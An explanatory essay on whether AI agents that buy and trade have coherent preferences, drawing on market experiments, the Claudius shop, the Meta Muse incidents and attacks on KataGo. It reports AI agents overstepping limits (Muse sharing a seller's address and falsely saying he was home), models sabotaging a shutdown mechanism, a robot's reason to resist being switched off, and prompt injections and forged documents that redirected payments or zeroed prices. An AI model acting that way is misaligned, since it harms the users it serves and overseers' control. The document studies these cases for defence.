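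When asked directly, the models preferred the better version 97% of the time. But only 59.5% of their seven-step comparisons with an unrelated outcome had no step in the wrong direction. This test is strict, because a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, and most comparisons moved in the right direction overall. GPT-5.4 scored 41%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54%. Letting these two models reason before answering raised their scores to 59% and 74%, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 80% to 71% with reasoning. The models did best on outcomes about life and species, and poorly on religion and personal freedom, where their training texts probably disagree more.

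Some inconsistency may come from a model switching between several coherent rankings. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- apples, bread, cheese;
- bread, cheese, apples;
- cheese, apples, bread.

A model that switches between several rankings can choose apples over bread two-thirds of the time, bread over cheese two-thirds of the time, and cheese over apples two-thirds of the time. Its overall preferences are then circular, even though each ranking is transitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found evidence for such mixtures by testing a stronger form of transitivity. If a model has one ranking with ordinary random noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this rule on every set of choices, by more than noise could explain.

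A dealer could make money from such a model without finding a stable cycle in its preferences. If the model ranks the options anew for each offer and pays $1 to swap for one it ranks higher, the dealer can keep offering swaps and collect $1 each time it accepts. This works only if the model acts on each answer and has no memory of what it has just paid.

The failures most relevant to trade are responses to details that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were highly transitive in economic choices and always favored more money over less, but were swayed by economically irrelevant features of the menu. Attitudes to risk also varied enough between models to imply different investments, so a user who switches models may end up with a different portfolio without intending to.

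A shopping agent also has to represent somebody else's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a person's description of what they wanted, asked the models to judge items with prices attached, and found that their judgments were inconsistent with one another. An agent may therefore be incoherent even when the shopper it acts for is coherent.

A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings that predicted 94% of new choices across seven models. But the models did not reliably perform better when offered outcomes they ranked highly. We therefore need to look at agents that trade.

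### Shopping in simulated markets

Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents acting for customers search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay for what they choose. The researchers set the customers' wishes and the businesses' prices, so they could calculate how well each customer could have done. The best models came close to that benchmark only when the search tool returned the right businesses.

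All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. Suppose three restaurants would supply the same meal for $14, $12 and $11, and the most expensive replies first. An agent that accepts the first offer makes its user pay $3 more than the lowest price and gives restaurants a reason to invest in fast replies instead of better food or lower prices.

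Taking the first offer can be coherent if delay is harmful or the offer might disappear. But if an agent could have waited without losing anything, and would have chosen the $11 meal if it had seen all three prices together, its choice depends on the order in which it sees the offers. This is closer to incoherence than most of the losses in real trials. It also weakens the protection that competition gives an inconsistent chooser, because a rival's better offer can't help an agent that has already bought.

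The researchers also tested dishonest businesses. Some made false claims about awards or popularity, and others planted instructions in their messages to override the customer's. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses when the planted instructions were strong enough. False claims alone also won extra payments from the two smaller models. Even a customer with coherent preferences would lose money when either tactic worked. False claims worked because the agent trusted evidence it should have doubted, whereas a planted instruction can redirect a payment without changing the agent's view of what is good value.

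In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online store and randomly varied products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how each affected what AI agents bought. Position had a strong effect, but the best position for one model could be a poor one for another. Updating a model could also change which products it favored.

The agents tended to avoid products labeled as sponsored and to favor those that the store endorsed. These reactions could be sensible if sellers pay to advertise products that would not sell otherwise and stores endorse good ones. If a store instead endorses whatever earns it the most, the agent's mistake is to trust the store. Reacting to a product's position can't be justified in the same way, because the researchers had shuffled the products, so position carried no information about quality.

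Sellers can learn these habits. When Allouah and colleagues let a seller's AI agent make small changes to a product's description, some products gained substantial market share without the seller having to cut the price or improve the product. Buyers may gain too if the new description makes true information easier to find. But if it only uses words that the buyer's agent happens to favor, the seller is exploiting a flaw in that agent.

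### When one agent bargains better than another

An agent can also lose money in bargaining by paying too much, even when it knows exactly what its user wants. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated consumer deals and found that models differed significantly in the deals they got for their users. Some went over the user's budget or accepted unreasonable terms. Going over a budget is a failure to follow instructions, and is only weak evidence about whether the agent's preferences are consistent.

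In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude trade real goods on behalf of 69 employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). The employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices, and each got a budget of $100. Their Claude agents then advertised, haggled and made deals for a week without checking with anyone. In the market whose results the employees later honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

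Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because this assignment was random, differences between the people are unlikely to explain any gap between the models' results.

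Participants with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one pair of deals, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

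The owner of the bike lost $27 through weak bargaining. Haiku's preferences could still have been entirely consistent, as long as it preferred $38 to keeping the bike, and nobody needed to lead it through a cycle of trades. The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how such a gap could arise. Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35, while Opus asked for $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed. Most of that $30 difference came from Haiku's opening price, which was already $25 below what Opus earned.

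People hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A seller who receives $38 for a bike doesn't see the $65 that another agent would have got, so he gets no signal that would make him switch, much like a gym member who stops going but whose bill stays the same.

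Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't reliably help. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they named higher asking prices at the start. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Instructions may matter more when people design and refine them for a contest. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. Agents with warm instructions tended to do better overall, while those with dominant instructions were especially good at claiming a larger share of the gains.

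One agent in Project Deal bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. Bargaining skill would not have prevented that purchase. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and the agent didn't know he already had one.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

Earlier, in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

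The shop lost money in several ways. Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

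The losses on the cubes and the invented account came from false beliefs. Claude gave the discounts because it put too much weight on what customers asked for, which Anthropic suspected was a result of training it to be a helpful assistant. An agent that wants both profit and happy customers can coherently give up some profit, as the restaurant owner who closes on Sundays does. But the shop's owners wanted it to make money. A person who hires an agent can therefore lose money even if the agent follows its own preferences perfectly.

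One episode does resemble an inconsistency over time. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its preferences may have changed whenever a customer asked for a favor, or it may have lost track of its decision because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

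Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and several changes to how the shop worked.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making a quote | Prices rose and promised delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic |
| The stock list always showed what each item had cost | Claudius had the figure it needed to avoid selling at a loss |
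| Claudius could request payment before ordering | The shop was less exposed to customers who ordered and didn't pay |
| A second AI agent became "CEO" | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A separate agent took over custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks |
| Anthropic gave firmer instructions | Claudius offered fewer unwise discounts |

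Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considered the compulsory research one of the most effective changes, but it could not measure the effect of each change separately because it changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. Customers had also grown tired of asking for deals.

Counting only discounts would give a misleading picture of the CEO's record, because refunds and store credits gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. The CEO also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so adding it was much less useful than adding a rule that both had to follow. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite the CEO.

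Claudius remained easy to deceive. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the CEO "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius wrongly trusted the employee and announced that the colleague had been elected the actual CEO, and the project's managers had to intervene. In another case, Claudius and the CEO agreed to lock in the price of a large quantity of onions for January, wrongly believing this was legal. They stopped only when somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

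Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions of the shop in their newsroom, and Joanna Stern reported in December 2025 that the shop had lost hundreds of dollars. The journalists persuaded the agent to make everything free and to order a PlayStation 5 for them. After a CEO agent took over to restore order, a reporter used forged company documents to remove it, and prices fell to zero again. These customers only had to invent an authority that the agent would obey, whereas running a money pump requires knowing the agent's preferences.

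Anthropic continued the business despite its losses, opening machines in New York and London. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. An experiment can survive losses that would ruin an ordinary shop if its sponsors think what they learn is worth the money.

### Trading contests with real money

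In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts, in a public contest called Alpha Arena. The models received the same market data and traded on their own for just over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's V3.1 about 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between 31% and 63%.

This contest can't establish which model trades best. The contracts let the models borrow to make larger bets, so luck had a large effect. Suppose a trader with no skill holds five times its capital in a currency whose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 3%. Over 17 days, the trader's return will have a standard deviation of about 60%. The winner's 22% gain and most of the losses are well within one standard deviation.

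Trading costs more reliably explain part of the losses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro traded much more often than the others and lost more than half its money. Some American households also earned less than the market because they traded frequently, but Gemini's result is much weaker evidence because it comes from a single account over two weeks.

The final balances don't show whether the losing models were incoherent or just wrong about prices. To test for incoherence, researchers would have to show a model the same data in a different order or format and check whether it switched to the opposite position. The tests of language models suggest that some would switch.

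### Agents that shop for the public

Companies began giving large numbers of consumers AI agents that can buy things in the autumn of 2026. Meta's Muse can browse, choose products and check out. In November, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its agents, called Dots, complete purchases. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports that the wallet was at first available only to a limited number of American subscribers to an expensive plan.

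The best-known dispute involved Muse, Meta's AI agent, and a keyboard that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that anybody was coming. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse told him that Robb was there, but Robb was not, and the family left after 20 minutes.

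No sale took place, so the harm was the buyer's wasted evening and Robb's loss of privacy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* report, Robb also said that Muse had accepted low offers without asking him. Muse may have bargained poorly or guessed wrong about the lowest price he would take.

Muse's permissions are harder to establish. Robb said he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* reports his later explanation that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let the agent act, though he had expected it to ask again before anyone visited. On this account, Muse acted on a broader reading of the setting than Robb's. But its message that Robb was at home was false.

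In another case, Muse caused problems for people who weren't using it. Mia Sato, a reporter for *The Verge*, asked it to put ten listings from the secondhand fashion site The RealReal into her cart, where the site holds items for 20 minutes. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* reports that Muse kept putting the listings back in her cart after the holds expired, so other shoppers couldn't buy them for hours. Sato didn't intend to buy them. Muse acted consistently, but it either misread how long she wanted the items held or gave no weight to other shoppers.

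A few news stories can't show how often consumer agents lose their users' money, because journalists tend to report strange incidents and a user who overpays by $3 may never find out. Many people also haven't let an agent buy anything for them. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

Asking the user before every purchase would prevent many of these mistakes, but would also remove much of the reason for having an agent. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a compromise. Its shopping agent is told to complete the purchase and avoid bothering the user. A second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and decides whether they justify buying. If they don't, the agent has to ask the user for confirmation. Because the second model isn't given the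 instruction to complete the purchase, that instruction can't influence its decision. The CEO agent in Anthropic's shop had no such separation, and it exchanged messages at night about "eternal transcendence" with the agent it was supposed to supervise.

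## Does the evidence about people carry over to AI agents?

The evidence about people carries over only in part. AI agents make some of the same mistakes as people, but developers can copy, test and retrain them, and the money they lose usually belongs to someone else. Some writers on AI argue that sufficiently advanced agents will be coherent even though people are not.

### From sure losses to coherent AI

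Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave an early version of this argument, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Put together, their reasoning is:

1. An incoherent agent will accept some series of trades or bets that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Competitors, or ordinary events, will lead it into such losses.
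3. The agent or its makers will remove the flaw that causes them.
4. Sufficiently advanced agents will therefore be coherent, or nearly so.

Yudkowsky uses choices like Allais's to show how a sure loss can arise. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Somebody is about to toss a coin, and she gets nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, her prize depends on a switch: $1 million at setting A, or a 90% chance of $5 million at setting B.

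The switch starts at A. Before the coin toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives her a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch there. If the coin lands tails, A now gives her $1 million for certain, which she prefers to B, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has then spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin lands heads, she has spent one cent and wins nothing at either setting.

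People have made choices like these for a long time without becoming coherent. Omohundro's explanation is that competitors only put pressure on the flaws they are currently exploiting. He argued that an AI system that can redesign itself could look for all its weaknesses, including ones nobody has found yet, and remove them if the repair does not take too many resources. If he is right, the survival of incoherent people is poor evidence about what such a system would be like.

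Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious than the fourth line of the list. Perfect coherence usually takes too much calculation, so even a very capable system may sometimes make circular choices. But people probably could not spot its unavoidable mistakes, so it would look roughly coherent to us. It might still lose money to another AI system that could spot them.

### Avoiding the loss without becoming coherent

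Thornley objects that no theorem establishes that incoherent agents must accept sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and the Dutch book theorems, which are, restrict only an agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument for expected utility. It implies that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility could switch to a policy that is better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

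An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money through a series of trades, though a simple policy can protect it. Suppose it owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and can't rank the pair against a wedding album. A dealer offers the album for both, and the agent accepts. He then offers to trade back the egg, without the dollar, for the album. The agent can't rank the egg against the album either, so it may accept, leaving it a dollar poorer.

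To prevent this, the agent can refuse anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the egg with the dollar, so it will not accept the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming and can work out what it would do at each later step. The agent also has to remember what it turned down, and Claudius, the office shopkeeper, seems to have had trouble remembering its own decision to abolish discounts.

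The woman with the switch has a similar defense. She can decide before the toss to move the switch to B and leave it there whatever happens, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. She then pays one penny and gets the gamble she wanted. But if the coin lands tails, she has to turn down a guaranteed million that she would by then prefer, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stick to the plan.

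Even where incoherence would lose an agent money, its developers may help users more by fixing other problems. A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each director's preferences are transitive, much like a language model that switches between three rankings. Companies keep using majority votes, presumably because few of them lose much by it. A coherent agent would still lose money to frauds, better-informed traders and stronger bargainers. In a month, a developer might save users more money by teaching a shopping agent to recognize false invoices than by removing the last few cycles from its preferences.

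An agent that can redesign itself may not want to remove the flaw. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A transitive successor has to give up at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it might pay to swap C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying for a worse outcome.

### A weaker pressure

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that the argument does not prove advanced AI will be coherent, but thinks it identifies a real pressure toward coherence. The agent may want to stop defeating its own aims, its makers may select for better results, or coherent rivals may outcompete it.

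Some critics object that coherence can't predict anything, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground might want to make exactly those twitches. Grace replies that coherence depends on what the agent is trying to do. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered.

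An observer could call this coherent if the assistant simply likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, its choices work against its own goals. The assistant, its maker and its user would then all have a reason to change how it chooses, and the change would show in its behavior. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

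AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out that these arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices could frustrate. Language models can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones they rank highly. For agents built on these models, pressure to become coherent is therefore more likely to come from developers and customers than from the agents' own desire to change.

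### How AI agents differ from people

A seller may be able to learn an AI agent's prices and preferences before trading with it, as experimenters did with people before running money pumps on them.

| Feature | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Each person has different inconsistencies | Every copy of a model may share a flaw |
| Testing by sellers | A seller has to experiment on real customers | A seller may be able to run the same model in private |
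| Speed | Time and boredom limit how much people trade | An agent can trade all night |
| Memory | People remember bad deals, though the lesson fades | An agent may start each task with no record of the last |
| Correction | Every newcomer has to learn | One update can change every copy |
| Spending limits | People break their own budgets | A payment system can refuse to go over the limit |
| Comparing terms | Reading every fee is tedious | Reading every fee is cheap |
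| Refusing to trade | People can ignore a stranger's offer | Developers can restrict an agent to trades its user requested |

Copying does the most to make AI agents more profitable to exploit than people. Suppose it costs a seller $10,000 to find a product description that makes a shopping agent overpay by $2. The seller would lose money if only one shopper used that agent. But if a million people use it and each buys once, the seller collects an extra $2 million. Slightly inconsistent people are often safe because exploiting them would cost a dealer more than he could take, but an agent with a million copies loses much of that protection.

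Private testing makes the search cheaper. StubHub had to test hidden fees on real customers. If a seller can get the model that a shopping agent uses, and each trial costs a cent, the seller can try 10,000 versions of a page for $100 without customers or regulators seeing the failed attempts. The seller still has to guess what instructions the agent's developer and user have added, so the results may not carry over perfectly.

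If a flaw allows repeated trades, an agent that trades faster can lose more. A money pump that takes $1 a minute would take $1,440 in a day. People in the money pump experiments soon learned to escape, but an agent that begins each conversation with no record of earlier trades might not notice the losses and could make the same mistake every time.

Several differences favor AI agents. Among people, inexperienced newcomers keep repeating old mistakes, as in day trading. If a developer corrects a shopping agent, new customers get the corrected version too, so they don't each have to learn from the old mistake. The update may introduce other faults, as when a new version of a model favors different products for no good reason.

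AI agents could prevent some of the most common consumer losses because they don't tire of comparing options. An agent could check every subscription each month and ask its user about any that had gone unused. It could also add shipping and service fees to every listed price before comparing sellers. In the earlier hotel example, hidden charges last only if enough guests are naive, so if agents checked the full price for most guests, they could end the practice for everyone. Agents that accept the first offer they receive would not have this effect.

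The simplest protection against a money pump is for the agent to have little to trade. The pump works only if the agent will give up what it has just bought. An agent told to buy one pair of running shoes, with no permission to sell anything, can overpay for the shoes but can't be led through a cycle of trades. An agent that manages investments or swaps goods for its user is more exposed.

### A Go program that keeps losing the same way

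The balance between these advantages and disadvantages depends partly on whether a developer can repair flaws faster than an opponent can find them. Researchers have tested this with Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human.

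Researchers trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. This works because KataGo does not detect the threat in time. Even when KataGo searched ten million possibilities before each move, it still lost 72% of games. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several of the best Go programs.

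KataGo lost because it misjudged which stones were safe. Its goal was clear, and its preferences were not circular. The only circle is in who beats whom, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the attacker.

A perfectly coherent player would not make this mistake. The rules of Go determine who wins from any position under perfect play, and a coherent agent must assign a probability of 1 to anything that is certain. No computer can do enough calculation to meet that standard, so an agent that is as coherent as anyone could reasonably ask may still make a mistake that an opponent can trigger repeatedly.

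Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to defend KataGo against the trick. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first, adding positions from the attack to the program's training games. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, its win rate rose from zero to 92%. The extra training took only 8% of the computing that had gone into the defense.

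Researchers also found an unrelated flaw that made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. Searching longer offered some protection. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that one new attack won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, but 27% when it searched 65,536.

For the second defense, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat nearly every earlier attacker, but the last one won 42% of games at 65,536 search steps per move, after training with about a quarter of the computing that KataGo had used. Finally, the team built a Go program on a different kind of neural network to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the attack.

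Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A developer who hears about a trick can therefore fix it quickly, but KataGo's fixes didn't cover slight variations that human players handle easily. An amateur who has heard about the trick can watch for rings of any shape, while KataGo needed training on each new kind of ring and couldn't learn between updates. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that change while the system is in use, which is closer to how a person responds to being cheated.

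A shopping agent is in some ways easier to protect than KataGo, because it can leave without buying and its user can get a refund, whereas KataGo has to finish the game. But a seller can write almost anything on a web page, while KataGo's opponent can only make legal moves on a small board.

### Who pays when software buys?

Unlike KataGo's losses at Go, a shopping agent's losses cost someone money, usually its user. The developer suffers only if users notice and leave, or if a court or a contract makes it responsible. This matters because traders in the models behind the survival index bet their own wealth and lose influence as they lose money, whereas an AI agent normally has no wealth to lose.

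In the United States, people can rarely get out of a purchase just because software made it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that lets programs form binding contracts even if no person has looked at the terms. The user is still a consumer, so ordinary rights, such as those covering faulty goods, should still apply. Federal law also limits what cardholders owe for unauthorized charges, but that may not help someone who let an agent use the card and then disagrees with what it bought.

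The law on deception is harder to apply. US regulators ask whether a claim is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. But a seller might use wording that no person would read but that reliably affects one company's agent. A court would then have to decide whether the consumer was misled, and whether it was reasonable to trust the agent.

In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused its software to buy currency for some customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine canceled the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the seller, whose program had also traded automatically. The court considered what the seller's programmer had known and intended, and found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake. Under the same reasoning, a seller who deliberately searched for a flaw in a shopping agent might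 fare worse.

### Which agents will customers keep?

An AI agent disappears when its developer withdraws it or its customers choose another. In some respects, this selection could work faster than selection among firms. Sidney Winter's conditions for selection included routines that stay the same and successful firms that grow. Every copy of a model can repeat the same routine, and a developer can supply another million copies, whereas the textile firms near Mumbai had to find trusted relatives to manage their expansion.

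Customers can only choose between agents based on what they see. Suppose one agent forgets a bill every month, and its user pays a $5 late fee. Another always pays on time but accepts the first offer it gets, so its choices depend on the order of the offers and its user pays $20 a month more in higher prices. The late fee appears on a statement, but the user never sees the cheaper offers. Customers may therefore abandon the first agent and keep the second, although the second costs them more. Anthropic employees likewise rated their deals as equally fair whether a stronger or a weaker agent bargained for them.

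Developers can uncover losses like these by showing an agent the same ten offers in different orders and calculating what it would have saved by always choosing the best one. If reviewers published such results, customers could favor agents that choose consistently. But a company that earns a commission from sellers might gain when its agent overpays, so it would have less reason to publish the comparison.

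Even with perfect information, customers would not select for coherence itself. Grace imagines a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and has an agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays. One Tuesday it buys her a red ball for $15. The agent is coherent, because it consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays, but the user still wants a different agent because this one doesn't share her preferences.

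An inconsistent agent that stays close to what its user wants, with small errors, could easily be a better product than a consistent one. Customers and developers have a reason to remove incoherence when it causes losses they can detect, but otherwise they may leave it alone. They have the same reason to remove mistaken beliefs and bad bargaining. This selection should produce agents that do well on the tasks people measure, and those agents may become more coherent on those tasks without becoming coherent in general.

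### Full coherence or a guarded exception?

A designer could try to make an agent as coherent as possible, or deliberately leave in a particular incoherence and limit how much anyone can take by exploiting it.

The best argument for full coherence is that it also prevents waste. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend on saving lives. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have saved more lives with the same money. If he spends the money so that no other choice would save more lives, his choices will look roughly as if he put a single price on a life, even if he refuses to think in those terms. A limit on trades would not prevent the waste in the first case, because nobody is cheating him and he is within his budget.

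The designer of a coherent agent also doesn't have to guess which trades an exploiter will offer, because an agent with no inconsistency can't be money-pumped. With an incoherent agent, a spending limit still allows small losses below the limit, and a rule against one series of trades may miss another.

The best argument for deliberately making an agent less coherent is that coherence makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Making its preferences more consistent would not remove that reason. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

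*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving up two of the four axioms of expected utility, one of which is continuity. Suppose a designer assigns a utility of 100 to obeying a shutdown order and 10 to finishing an ordinary task. The agent will obey until it meets a task worth more than 100. Under their proposal, the agent would instead compare options on obedience first and consider the task only when the options are equally obedient, so no task could outweigh the order.

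This exception can also cost money. An agent that puts obedience before everything else may pay a fixed sum to avoid any risk of disobeying, even one in a billion. A swindler could threaten to tamper with the off switch unless the agent pays $100. Paying wouldn't be a certain loss by the agent's own standards, because it would reduce a risk the agent cares about. The agent might also reason that the swindler is probably lying and that spending the $100 elsewhere would reduce the risk more. A spending limit would cap the loss if the agent reasoned badly.

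Benavoli and colleagues would also give up completeness. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare the answers but has to pick one may pick differently next time, and her choices will then look irrational to the system learning from her. In their model, a system that is overconfident about her preferences and treats her as irrational has less reason to let her overrule it. Letting her say that she can't compare the two answers would avoid this.

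Incomplete preferences might also help with shutdown directly. An extra dollar of profit is enough to make an agent prefer to continue if it was indifferent between stopping and continuing, but it need not change anything if the agent has no preference because it can't compare the two. The same insensitivity could let a dealer take a dollar from the owner of the Fabergé egg, so a designer who uses it to help with shutdown also has to guard against such losses.

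Thornley's policy could serve as the guard. A separate program could record everything the agent has given up and block any trade that would return one of those things but leave the agent with less money than it had before. This would stop a money pump without working out which of the agent's preferences are inconsistent, and it would work even if the model forgot its earlier trades. It would sometimes block a sensible trade, such as when an investor has a good reason to buy back a share at a higher price than they sold it for. The program could ask the user in those cases.

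Limits of this kind have done well against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defenses against malicious instructions hidden in what agents read. The strongest defenses restricted which sources could supply the details of an agent's actions, rather than trying to recognize malicious text.

Omohundro would be less optimistic about guards on a very capable agent, because he expects such an agent to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. It might get round a spending limit by opening a second account or persuading its user to raise the limit. A designer should therefore have the bank or another separate system enforce the limit, but should not rely on the limit to contain an agent with a strong reason to get round it.

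An agent that buys groceries has little to gain from deliberate incoherence, so it makes sense to remove inconsistencies wherever they are easy to test for. For an agent that could do serious harm by refusing to stop, reliable shutdown would be worth losing a few dollars to a swindler, if incoherence really does make shutdown reliable. Such an agent could also be consistent about prices and products but refuse any offer to ignore a shutdown order.
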